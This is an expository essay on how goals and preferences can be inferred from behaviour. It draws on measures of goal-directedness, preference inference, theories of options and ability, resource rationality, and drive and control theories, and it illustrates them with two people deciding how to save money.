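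The test's result depends on which facts the experimenter includes. If Mara saves to win her sister's good opinion, but the experimenter's model leaves the sister out, the test will label savings as Mara's ultimate goal. The proof also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change they learn about. Jon might want very much to save but still not call the bank, and the test would then wrongly indicate that savings don't matter to him.

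### Scoring a goal by its predictions

The test in *Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) prefer a measure that comes in degrees, as Dennett's view suggests. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than a random guess does.

A prediction needs some allowance for mistakes, since an incompetent agent may still have a goal. For every level of success, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. When there is only one decision to make, these policies have the form

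$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d',s]}},$$

where $d$ is the choice, $s$ is what the agent observes, and $E[U \mid d,s]$ is the expected utility of that choice. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ rises it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ with $n$ options is its average advantage over a random guess, at whichever $\beta$ predicts it best:

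$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; E_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. A random guess gets $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

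The score doesn't change if we multiply the utility function by a positive constant or add a constant to it, as it should be, since neither affects what the agent prefers. It is zero for a goal that the agent can't influence. Because $\beta$ can be negative, an agent that reliably does as badly as possible scores as high as one that reliably does as well as possible. If the goal is average savings, "no change" is the worst of the four plans, but Jon would score $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for always choosing it, the same as Mara does for always choosing the transfer. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that reliably terrible results are no accident either, but they mention that one could make such scores negative. The negative version is clearly better for judging whether people pursue their stated objectives.

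The measure also works when the observer doesn't know the goal and must search for the utility function that best predicts the agent's behaviour. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. Measured against the actual goal, the agent's score fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of purpose, because many policies achieve it. But when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the one it was given.

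If this search could use any utility function, the twitching robot would count as an optimizer again, because every policy without randomness gets the maximum score when its goal can be "perform these very actions". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance which facts the goal may concern and excluding the system's own actions. A system may therefore score low only because the chosen facts omit the ones its goal concerns.

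### Missing cheese and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticises such measures using variations on the mouse example. In the first, the grid has no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is following an optimal strategy. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its best behaviour and its random behaviour are the same. The paper grants that the stone may not be a problem for the 2024 measure, which gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome.

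In the next case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The paper suggests that the result depends on how one models the situation, since the mouse makes choices that lead to different states on the way. But if every choice has the same expected utility, the formula above predicts random behaviour at every $\beta$, and the score is zero. The same is true of the grid without cheese. These cases refute the simple idea that a system has a goal if it behaves optimally for that goal. They show a milder problem with the 2024 measure, which can't detect a goal that the system is bound to reach or bound to miss. It therefore gives the same score to a mouse that wants to reach the black hole and one that wants to avoid it.

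The paper's question about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Mara may want to save as much as she can, to save more than her sister, or to have 3,000 for a trip. An experimenter could tell some of these goals apart by changing the circumstances, as in *Discovering Agents*. For example, they could test whether Mara tries to save more if her sister starts saving 4,000. But there will always be finer distinctions that no experiment has yet tested.

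Other agents add a further complication. When two mice compete for the same cheese and can see what each other does, one that walks away may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and the other's best move depends on which. Each mouse has to model the other's model of itself, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A measure designed for a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically can therefore fail even when both mice have simple goals.

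Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Other programs were then used to identify each network's task from its weights, and they did no better than chance. The authors think this is because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They admit that the programs may have been unsuited to the job, and the failure of two methods is weak evidence about what a better one could find.

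They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property of a system, and that a measurement only shows how well a particular model fits the system. Dennett might not have objected to that conclusion, and the authors accept that the measures can be useful if people state their assumptions. There may be no definite answer to whether Mara is goal-directed, but there is one to whether her savings predict her choice among these four plans better than chance does.

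### Opposite wishes, identical behaviour

A goal that predicts someone's behaviour well may still not be their goal, because behaviour depends on how people plan as well as on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ gives a score to each action in each situation, and the *planner* $p$ turns those scores into a policy, with all the person's skills and mistakes included:

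$$\pi = p(R).$$

An observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even with this knowledge, the observer cannot rule out any reward function $R$, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and produces the observed behaviour.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that this preference favours absurd explanations. Here are three for Jon's behaviour:

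| What Jon wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | He does what he does, whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does | As badly as possible |

Any pair that fits Jon has to reproduce his behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three absurd pairs adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so they are almost as simple as an explanation of his behaviour can be.

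A sensible explanation would say that Jon wants some savings and some peace, dreads forms and has weak self-control. It would also have to specify how strong the dread is and when it affects him. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that this takes extra information. They argue that people's errors are complicated, that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as an error, and that even one person's view can change from day to day.

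They don't need the conjecture for a second result, which is more troubling. Take the sensible pair $(p,R)$ and reverse both parts. The new planner, $-p$, treats every reward function as the original would treat its negative, so

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so "Jon wants to save but often plans badly" is about as simple as "Jon wants to be poor, and his mistakes keep leaving him with money". An assistant that chose the wrong explanation would work hard against him. The paper also cites a theorem which implies that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible. Jon's behaviour alone can't rule that function out.

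All of this assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that gave the sensible pair a one-letter name, but they would need to already know which pair that was.

The methods described earlier avoid the problem only by assuming something about the planner. Afriat's theorem assumes the shopper is a maximiser who likes having more. The comparison of agents and devices allows only random errors, as does the 2024 measure in its own way. Jon's errors aren't random if he backs away from every form, and someone using a method that assumes random errors will tend to conclude that he doesn't care much about money. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same complaint about revealed preference, that failing to achieve a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

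They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as planning well, and that no amount of observation could establish these. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Some researchers assume particular errors, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate a person's preferences and the size of the error together. Others start from a planner that makes only random errors and adjust it to fit the data.

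Looking at how a person reaches a decision can also help to identify their goal. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have decided from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She acts the same way in both cases, although her goals are opposite. Someone who could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner would know much more about her goal, provided they had correctly identified those processes in her brain. This is the same difficulty that misleading labels cause in a program, although a brain has no labels at all.

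Most people would consider the matter settled if they watched Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because they assume that she wouldn't blunder in so simple a situation. The same assumption would help with Jon. If he always takes the larger of two sums offered to him, and nobody plans badly when the choice is that easy, then he doesn't want to be poor. His choices still wouldn't show how much he minds the paperwork.

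## Choosing the best of the options one can carry out

Suppose we know that Mara and Jon both want more money rather than less. We still can't judge their choices until we know what they could have chosen. Mara has a 20% chance of keeping to a strict budget, so starting one would save her, on average,

$$0.2 \times 6{,}000 + 0.8 \times 500 = 1{,}600.$$

That is barely more than the monthly reminder would save her. The automatic transfer is therefore the best plan Mara can carry out, although it is second best on paper. Jon's choice, changing nothing, comes last on both lists.

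The order depends on Mara's self-control as well as on the bank. If her chance of keeping the budget were $p$, attempting it would beat the transfer whenever

$$6{,}000p + 500(1-p) > 3{,}000,$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 5/11, or about 45%. A more disciplined saver with the same four plans would be wrong to copy her.

Any theory of choice needs to limit what counts as an option. Hedden (2012) points out in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that we can calculate an expected utility for any proposition. "Someone found a cure for cancer two weeks ago" has a very high expected utility, but nobody ought to bring it about now, because nobody can. Philosophers have written much more about how to rank options than about what determines which options a person has, as *Options as mentalia* (2026) also notes.

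### Plans that may fail

Agents are often uncertain what they are able to do, which makes it hard to limit the options to those they can carry out. In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, the philosopher John Pollock (2002) imagines choosing between a film in town and a book at home when there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the film averages only over what happens if he goes, so it ignores the chance that the strike will stop him from going. The same mistake would let Mara score the budget at 6,000.

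The usual solution is to calculate the expected value of trying to do something, which accounts for the chance of failure. In Pollock's example, you are offered 10 dollars to wiggle your left index finger ten minutes from now, or 100 dollars to wiggle your right one, which is numb from a paralysing drug that may not have worn off by then. Trying to wiggle the right finger is worth 100 dollars times the chance that it will move, so it is the better choice if that chance is above 10%.

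But people can't always try. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn to ash can't even try to paint it red. Pollock therefore multiplies the gain from trying by the probability of being able to try:

$$U(A) = P(\text{can try } A)\,\big[EV(\text{try } A) - EV(\text{do nothing} \mid \text{can try } A)\big].$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the bank will withdraw the automatic transfer before Mara sets it up, in which case she would change nothing and save 1,000. The transfer then scores $0.5 \times (3{,}000 - 1{,}000) = 1{,}000$, and the budget, which she can certainly attempt, scores $1{,}600 - 1{,}000 = 600$, so she should still plan on the transfer. Halving the full 3,000 would wrongly rank the transfer below the budget, at 1,500 against 1,600, because it leaves out the 1,000 she would save if the transfer were withdrawn. Pollock shows that his formula is equivalent to comparing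 policies of the form "try this if you can". Mara's policy of using the transfer if it is available saves 2,000 on average, compared with 1,600 for the budget.

### Decisions as options

Hedden wants a list of options that a person can use when deciding. He therefore requires that she can do each option and believes she can, and that people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. In his example, a hiker named Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to wade across, and that would be best for her, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. It would be equally odd to say that Jane should cross while her double, who has the same thoughts but faces a creek too strong for her to cross, should go home.

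Hedden's solution is to define a person's options as the decisions she can make at that moment. Mara can decide to try to keep the budget all year, but she can't choose to succeed. She can score the decision to try by what she expects to follow from it. If she knows that her chance of success is 20%, the score is 1,600, as before. But if she wrongly believes that it is 60%, the decision looks worth $0.6 \times 6{,}000 + 0.4 \times 500 = 3{,}800$, and on Hedden's account she ought to make it. His account therefore tests whether a choice made sense given what the person believed, so she can pass the test even if she could have carried out a better plan.

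Pollock had already rejected the idea that options are decisions, because a decision can have effects of its own. Deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry, but running might not, because she might get excited about the campaign. He thinks her anger at the decision has no bearing on whether he should run. Hedden draws the opposite conclusion from the case of a churchgoer who believes that God punishes people for deciding to skip church but not for oversleeping. Hedden thinks she should count the punishment against deciding to stay at home, even if any absence would probably be accidental. This seems right, since nobody can follow advice to accidentally oversleep.

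Hedden faces a harder problem from the kind of thought experiment that Filan borrowed for his example of the bank that enrols Mara by February. Mara could have a double with the same beliefs and desires, watched by a demon who will strike the double down if she is about to decide on the transfer. The double can't make that decision, so she lacks the option. Hedden requires that people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options, so Mara must lack it too. *Options must be external* (2020) argues that, because such cases are always possible, Hedden's requirements together imply that nobody ever has any options. Hedden had anticipated this kind of case and replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone watched by a demon. The 2020 paper instead rejects the requirement that people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. The paper's answer is better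 for judging whether Mara did the best she could, because what she could do depends partly on the bank.

### Professor Procrastinate

Failures of self-control are harder to classify than external obstacles, because they are also the person's own choices. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) describes the standard example, Professor Procrastinate. A student needs comments on a paper before presenting it as a job talk. If the professor agrees to review it and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. If he agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to write the review, but he would not do so if he agreed to.

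*Actualists* say that he should decline, because things would actually go better if he declined than if he agreed. *Possibilists* say that he should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to him over his life. Both accept that he can write the review, but they disagree about whether "agree and write it" is among the options that determine what he ought to do.

Ability has two senses here. In the first, the professor can agree and write the review because he can take the first step and will then be able to take the next. In the second, he can do so only if wanting to do so now would lead him to write it later. Mara can keep a strict budget in the first sense, because each day she can leave her money in the bank. In the second sense she probably can't, because no resolution she makes in January will reliably last until December. The definition of an executable option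 includes self-control among an agent's limits, so it is close to the second sense.

The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If Mara starts the budget because keeping it would be best, and then gives it up in March, she ends the year with 500. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to start the budget and keep it, and a conditional one to choose the transfer if she is not going to keep it. They can also agree that a friend should recommend the transfer, since that is the best the friend can do. The reply makes possibilism consistent, but the unconditional obligation is then a poor guide for someone who knows she won't fulfil all of it.

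Actualism has the opposite problem. It seems to let people off too easily, because the professor escapes an obligation by being someone who would be lazy. Some versions also give him two obligations that he can't fulfil together, one to decline the review and another to agree and write it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter replied in a 1986 paper, from which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) takes its example, that the conflict would disappear if he did agree and write the review. He would then have had no obligation to decline, because that obligation depends on its being true that he wouldn't write the review if he agreed.

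Jackson and Pargetter also insisted on separating the scoring of options from their selection. In a passage that appears in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say that the right set of options depends on the question one wants to answer. In the savings example, "Which plan should Mara set up in January?" and "Could Mara have saved 6,000?" are both sensible questions, and they need different sets of options.

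Hedden usefully answers the charge of leniency. He thinks a professor who expects to procrastinate should decide to decline, and makes no mistake in doing so. But we can still criticise the professor for being weak-willed, for past weakness that gave him reason to doubt himself, or for believing without good evidence that he would fail. Likewise, if Jon is sure he would never finish the bank's form, he may be right not to start it, but we can still object to whatever makes him so sure.

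### When thinking has a price

An agent also has to find the best option it can carry out, and searching takes time. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an extreme example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. According to standard theory, someone betting on a remote digit of $\pi$ should compute the digit first, because it follows logically from what she already knows. This would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize.

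Simon proposed that people often *satisfice*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least 5 dollars and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff in the second gamble is between 5.50 and 9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five. The choice depends on what counts as good enough. A saver who would be content with 2,500 and looks at the reminder first will reject it and then stop at the transfer, while one who would be content with 1,000 can accept "no change" without looking at the other options.

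Satisficing can be the best policy when looking further takes time or other resources. Suppose Mara has found the transfer and thinks there is a 10% chance that another bank would pay her 200 more. Checking is worth 20 to her on average, so if it takes an hour she values at 30, she should stop. Lieder and Griffiths report a proof by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing is optimal for certain problems in which gathering information uses such resources, if the threshold for "good enough" is adapted to the problem.

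Sen's 1997 paper distinguishes settling for an option because one can't rank it against another from failing to find the best one. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other is better. A maximal option can fail to be optimal only when some options aren't ranked against each other. Sen uses the example of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. If the ass has no ranking of the two, both haystacks are maximal but neither is optimal. Starving is worse than eating from either, so it is neither maximal nor optimal. Mara might face a similar choice if a pension plan would save her more than the transfer but lock the money away until she retires. If she can't rank the two, she can take either without choosing something worse. A satisficer, in contrast, may pass over a plan that she would rank higher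 if she looked at it.

### From the best action to the best program

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian moved the question from actions to the programs that select them in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program $l$ is *bounded-optimal* for a machine $M$ in an environment $E$ if no other program that the machine can run would do better:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

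Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, and $V$ is how well the machine does on average with a given program. Because $L_M$ is finite, at least one program in it has the highest $V$, so this standard is attainable, unlike a demand for the best action every time. Speed matters because the world changes while the machine computes. An essay on Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is no use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

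A bounded-optimal program can therefore choose a bad action. "Pick the plan that needs no monthly effort" might be the best rule for someone with Mara's time and memory, even if it occasionally leads her to a poor account.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to people under the name *resource rationality*. For a single decision, and leaving out some of their notation, the best method is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( E[u(\text{result of } h)] - E[\text{cost of } h] \Big),$$

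where $H$ contains the methods that a person's brain can carry out. The cost is what she could have done with the time and attention instead. Suppose Mara could spend ten hours comparing every account and be sure of saving 3,000, or spend fifteen minutes copying her sister and save 2,800 on average. If an hour is worth 30 to her, the full comparison scores $3{,}000 - 300 = 2{,}700$ and copying scores $2{,}800 - 7.50 = 2{,}792.50$, so she should copy. If an hour is worth only 15, the full comparison wins.

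Solving this formula looks even harder than choosing an account. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people seldom have to solve it, because evolution, learning and development have already supplied good rules for most decisions. They admit that those processes have limits too, so the rules will be imperfect. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Patricia Rich and colleagues press that point against a similar claim about simple heuristics. They argue that finding a good set of heuristics can itself be an intractable problem, and that relying on evolution to find it doesn't make the problem tractable. Bank forms are also certainly too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

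### Stopping near the anchor

The best-known application of resource rationality is to anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay too close to the number they start from (the anchor). Psychologists have usually treated it as an error. In *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018), Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and two colleagues model a person who starts at the anchor and improves the estimate through small mental adjustments. Each adjustment takes time, and later ones remove less error on average than earlier ones.

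A simplified version shows why it can pay to stop early. Suppose the anchor is 80 too low, each adjustment halves the remaining error, each unit of error costs 1, and each adjustment costs $c$. The total cost after $n$ adjustments is

$$80 \times 2^{-n} + cn.$$

If $c = 8$, the total is 36 after two adjustments, 34 after three and 37 after four. The person should stop after three, with the estimate still 10 too low. If $c = 2$, she should make five adjustments, which leave an error of 2.5. So the bias should grow as time becomes more important relative to accuracy.

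The same four researchers tested this in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018) by separately varying the penalties for taking time and for making errors. In two experiments, people adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had produced the anchor themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. This is evidence against the idea that anchoring is a fixed flaw. It is weaker evidence that people stop adjusting at the best point, because almost any theory in which people try harder when effort is better rewarded would predict the same directions of change.

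### Excuses and measurements

These accounts make it easy to treat Jon's behaviour as optimal, either by assuming he couldn't carry out the better plans or by counting the effort they would take against them. One step of resource-rational analysis is to revise the assumed problem or the assumed limits when a model's predictions don't match what people do, and then try again. With enough revisions, a researcher could make any behaviour look optimal.

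Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complains that Lieder and Griffiths's method for building models sometimes turns into the claim that people are resource-rational. A researcher can assume optimal use of resources to generate hypotheses without having any evidence that the assumption is true. In their reply to commentators, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) again describe their proposal as an advance in method. Their original article says it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and it allows an analysis to end with a large gap between people and the model if the researcher has made a reasonable attempt to base the limits on evidence.

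Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, states the condition as follows: if this is what it means for things to go well for an agent, and these are the limits on its capacities, then this is the best it can do. Mathematics may settle the conclusion, but not the two premises. A researcher must establish the limits separately from the choice they are meant to explain in order to learn anything about a person from such a result.

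In *Statistical Decision Theory and the Selection of Rapid, Goal-Directed Movements* (2003), Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy tested whether people choose the best place to aim given how inaccurate their movements are. Participants had a fraction of a second to touch a small target on a screen. Touching the target won points, but touching a circle that overlapped it lost points. The researchers measured how widely each person's touches scattered, then calculated where someone with that scatter should aim. People whose touches scatter more should aim further from the penalty circle, even though they will miss the target more often. Most participants aimed close to the best point for their own scatter and won nearly as much as they could have.

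This is good evidence that people choose the best of the options they can carry out, although it concerns a quick movement with immediate feedback. It also shows how to avoid the circular excuse, because the researchers measured each participant's unsteadiness instead of inferring it from a low score. That measurement implied a particular aim, which the participant could have failed to choose.

People can also fall short of a standard of this kind. In another common experiment, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, at their own pace, and earn a point for each correct answer. Waiting brings more evidence but leaves time for fewer judgements. Someone who gets 95% right at three seconds each earns about 0.32 points a second, while someone who gets 85% right at two seconds each earns about 0.43. In the usual model, a person adds up the evidence for each side and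 answers when the difference reaches a threshold. Lieder and Griffiths report that Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out the threshold that earns the most points per second, and that people gather more evidence than that before they answer.

We could easily still count these people as maximisers by supposing that they dislike being wrong, and perhaps they do. But a dislike strong enough to explain the delay should also show up elsewhere, for example in how much they would pay to avoid an error that loses them no points. Without a check like this, supposing that they dislike being wrong only redescribes the delay.

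A similar check would work for Jon. Suppose he receives a tax form as long and dull as the bank's, and fills it in within a week to claim a refund of 200. This would show that he can complete such a form and that 200 is enough to make the bother worthwhile. The transfer would have left him 2,000 better off than changing nothing, so unless something else about the bank's form stops him, neither inability nor bother excuses his choice.

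## Drives as what behaviour maximises

Jon may be able to fill in the bank's form, know that doing so would leave him 2,000 better off, and still keep it in a drawer. One explanation is that people act to satisfy drives such as hunger, fear or loneliness, and that a stated goal like saving money is at most one influence on what they do.

The psychologist Clark Hull gave the idea its best-known form in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). A bodily need, such as a lack of water, produces a drive, and an action that reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. If a thirsty rat turns left in a maze and finds water, it learns to turn left.

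Drive reduction dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it didn't easily explain some facts. Food injected into a vein reduces hunger, yet animals don't find it rewarding. They find saccharin rewarding, although it has no calories. People work for money, which doesn't feed or warm anyone by itself. And animals eat, drink and shiver before they have any shortage to correct.

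### Reward as a fall in distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt Hull's theory to deal with these facts. They describe an animal's internal state by a list of levels $h_i$, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a preferred level $h_i^*$ called its *setpoint*. The drive is the distance between the two, combined over the whole list:

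$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}.$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ determine how fast the drive grows as the levels move away from their setpoints. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r = D(\text{before}) - D(\text{after}).$$

With $n=4$ and $m=2$, the drive for a single level is the squared distance from its setpoint. If the setpoint is 10 and the current level is 6, the drive is 16.

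| New level | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 14 | 16 | 0 |

Moving to 12 supplies twice as much as moving to 9 but is less rewarding, because it overshoots. A meal that took the animal beyond 14 would be a punishment.

When the drive depends on more than one level, a strong need makes other rewards less valuable. If the animal is also 5 units short of water, the meal that takes its food level from 6 to 9 reduces the total drive from about 29.7 to 25.0, so it is worth 4.7 instead of 15. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

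Their main theorem concerns animals that discount the future, giving a reward $t$ steps away only $\gamma^t$ of its full weight, with $\gamma$ below 1. For any path that ends at the setpoint,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the path that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted deviation. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$. An animal that goes from 6 to 9 and then to 10 collects $15 + 0.9 \times 1 = 15.9$. One that goes from 6 to 7 and then to 10 collects $7 + 0.9 \times 9 = 15.1$, because it stays hungry for longer. Without discounting, any path from 6 to 10 would collect 16, even one on which the animal nearly starved. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount.

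The theorem follows from the definition of reward, so it isn't evidence that animals pursue either aim. The evidence has to come from behaviour that Hull's theory couldn't explain. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days, the injections lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day, the signal came without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves in advance, as a learner trying to reduce future deviation would but a simple corrective reflex wouldn't.

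Keramati and Gutkin explain saccharin and injected food by proposing that animals estimate from taste how much a food will reduce the drive. In an experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent it straight to the stomach. But when animals received water by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped. Reward seems to depend on how much an animal expects its thirst to fall, and satisfaction on how much it actually falls. Money can become rewarding because people learn to value whatever predicts food or warmth.

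### What Jon's dread would have to be like

To apply the theory to Jon, suppose that the form in the drawer leaves him with a mild worry about money, which gives him a drive of 1 every day. Filling it in would raise his drive to 25 for a day, then end the worry for good. If he leaves the form alone, his discounted deviation is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is 100 if his daily $\gamma$ is 0.99, so he should fill in the form and accept the 25. Leaving it is better only if $\gamma$ is below 0.96, in which case a worry a month away counts less than a third as much as one today. So "he dreads forms" is only a partial explanation, because a short burst of dread can outweigh a long worry only if the dread is very strong or Jon discounts very steeply.

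We would have to measure these quantities separately from Jon's choice about the form. He could rate his dread, or wear a heart-rate monitor, with the form open and again after he puts it away. We could estimate his discounting from how much extra unpleasant work he would accept next week to avoid an hour of it today. We would also need to know how much money he feels he needs. If 1,000 is already enough for him, he has no worry for the transfer to relieve.

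### Goals as setpoints

A preferred level of savings isn't a bodily need, so Jon's case requires a broader theory. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from a problem with treating people as reward maximisers. A program learning a video game receives points, and a monkey in a laboratory receives juice, because a researcher has decided what to reward. Outside the laboratory, an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out for itself what they are worth.

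Juechems and Summerfield propose that people compute value from the distance to internal goals, much as the animals in Keramati and Gutkin's model do with food and water. For people, these goals also include financial stability, moral worth and professional status. In their account, a student who decides to become a lawyer adopts that goal without comparing the total reward of every possible career. Whatever brings her closer to it, such as studying for an exam, then becomes rewarding.

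They accept that money seems a poor fit for a setpoint, since people who get rich often want to be richer. To support the idea of wealth setpoints, they cite a study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when fares were plentiful. But Henry Farber (2015), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain and Other Labor Supply Lessons from Cab Drivers*, later used far more data and found that drivers mostly worked longer when they could earn more.

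Brain imaging gives the proposal some support. In one study, people made a series of gambles in which their past winnings had no bearing on the best choice. Activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, nonetheless followed how much they had accumulated. This suggests that the brain keeps track of wealth, but not that it has a target level of wealth.

In another study, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. If they had 2 lions and 6 elephants, for example, a third lion would raise their earnings but a seventh elephant wouldn't. Their choices depended about equally on which animal they had fewer of and on how many of each they were offered, and activity in one brain region tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance. But the experimenters paid for balance, so someone who cared only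 about money would also have reduced the imbalance. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting both animals into money limits what the study can show.

People can steer towards a setpoint without coming close to minimising their deviation from it. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, asked people to manage an imaginary farm by bringing five measures close to given values within ten rounds. The score combined the final distance from the target with a small penalty for resources used, so lower was better. The median among 111 participants was 116.0, compared with 4.7 for the best possible strategy and about 515 for a model that did nothing. People typically adjusted two inputs at a time, while the best strategy adjusted four. Models with limited attention or limited planning fitted their choices much better than the optimal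 model did.

### Controlling what one perceives

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the engineer and psychologist William Powers explained this kind of steering by arguing that people vary their actions to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values. A driver in a gusty wind turns the wheel back and forth, so her hand movements look erratic, but the car stays in the middle of the lane as she sees it. Higher levels of control set the reference values for lower ones. She keeps to the lane because she wants to get home, and perhaps she wants to get home because she likes to be a punctual parent.

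Powers's theory does not need reward, because the gap between perception and reference drives the action directly. It also offers a practical way to test whether someone is controlling a quantity, which is to disturb it gently and see whether they cancel the disturbance. If Jon keeps his savings near 1,000, a gift of 500 should lead him to spend more, and an unexpected bill should lead him to spend less. If he is controlling his dread, neither should have much effect, but he should quickly put a reminder from the bank in the drawer with the form. If his sister set up a transfer for him, Jon would probably leave it running, which is evidence against a target of 1,000 and consistent with him controlling his dread.

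Richard Ngo, who writes on AI and agency, applies control to a person's whole life in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A *goal-model* represents how someone wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how they think it is. Ngo contrasts this with a utility function, which gives a number to every possible world. An architect with a cathedral in mind may not know how to score all the other cathedrals she might build, or what odds she would accept between two of them, but she can tell which changes bring the building closer to her vision. Ngo's proposal therefore differs from Keramati and Gutkin's, whose calculations need a number for the distance.

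Ngo thinks control works best close to a goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course, but a teenager who hopes to become one must first choose among plans, which is selection rather than control. He suggests that the criteria for that choice come from another control process, in which people choose goals that fit their conceptions of themselves, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", and ignore evidence that doesn't fit.

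If Ngo is right, a stated objective can serve a purpose even if the person never acts on it. Jon may think of himself as sensible, and telling people that he wants to save as much as possible helps him keep thinking so. Opening his bank statement would not help, so he would have reason both to state the goal and to avoid finding out how he was doing.

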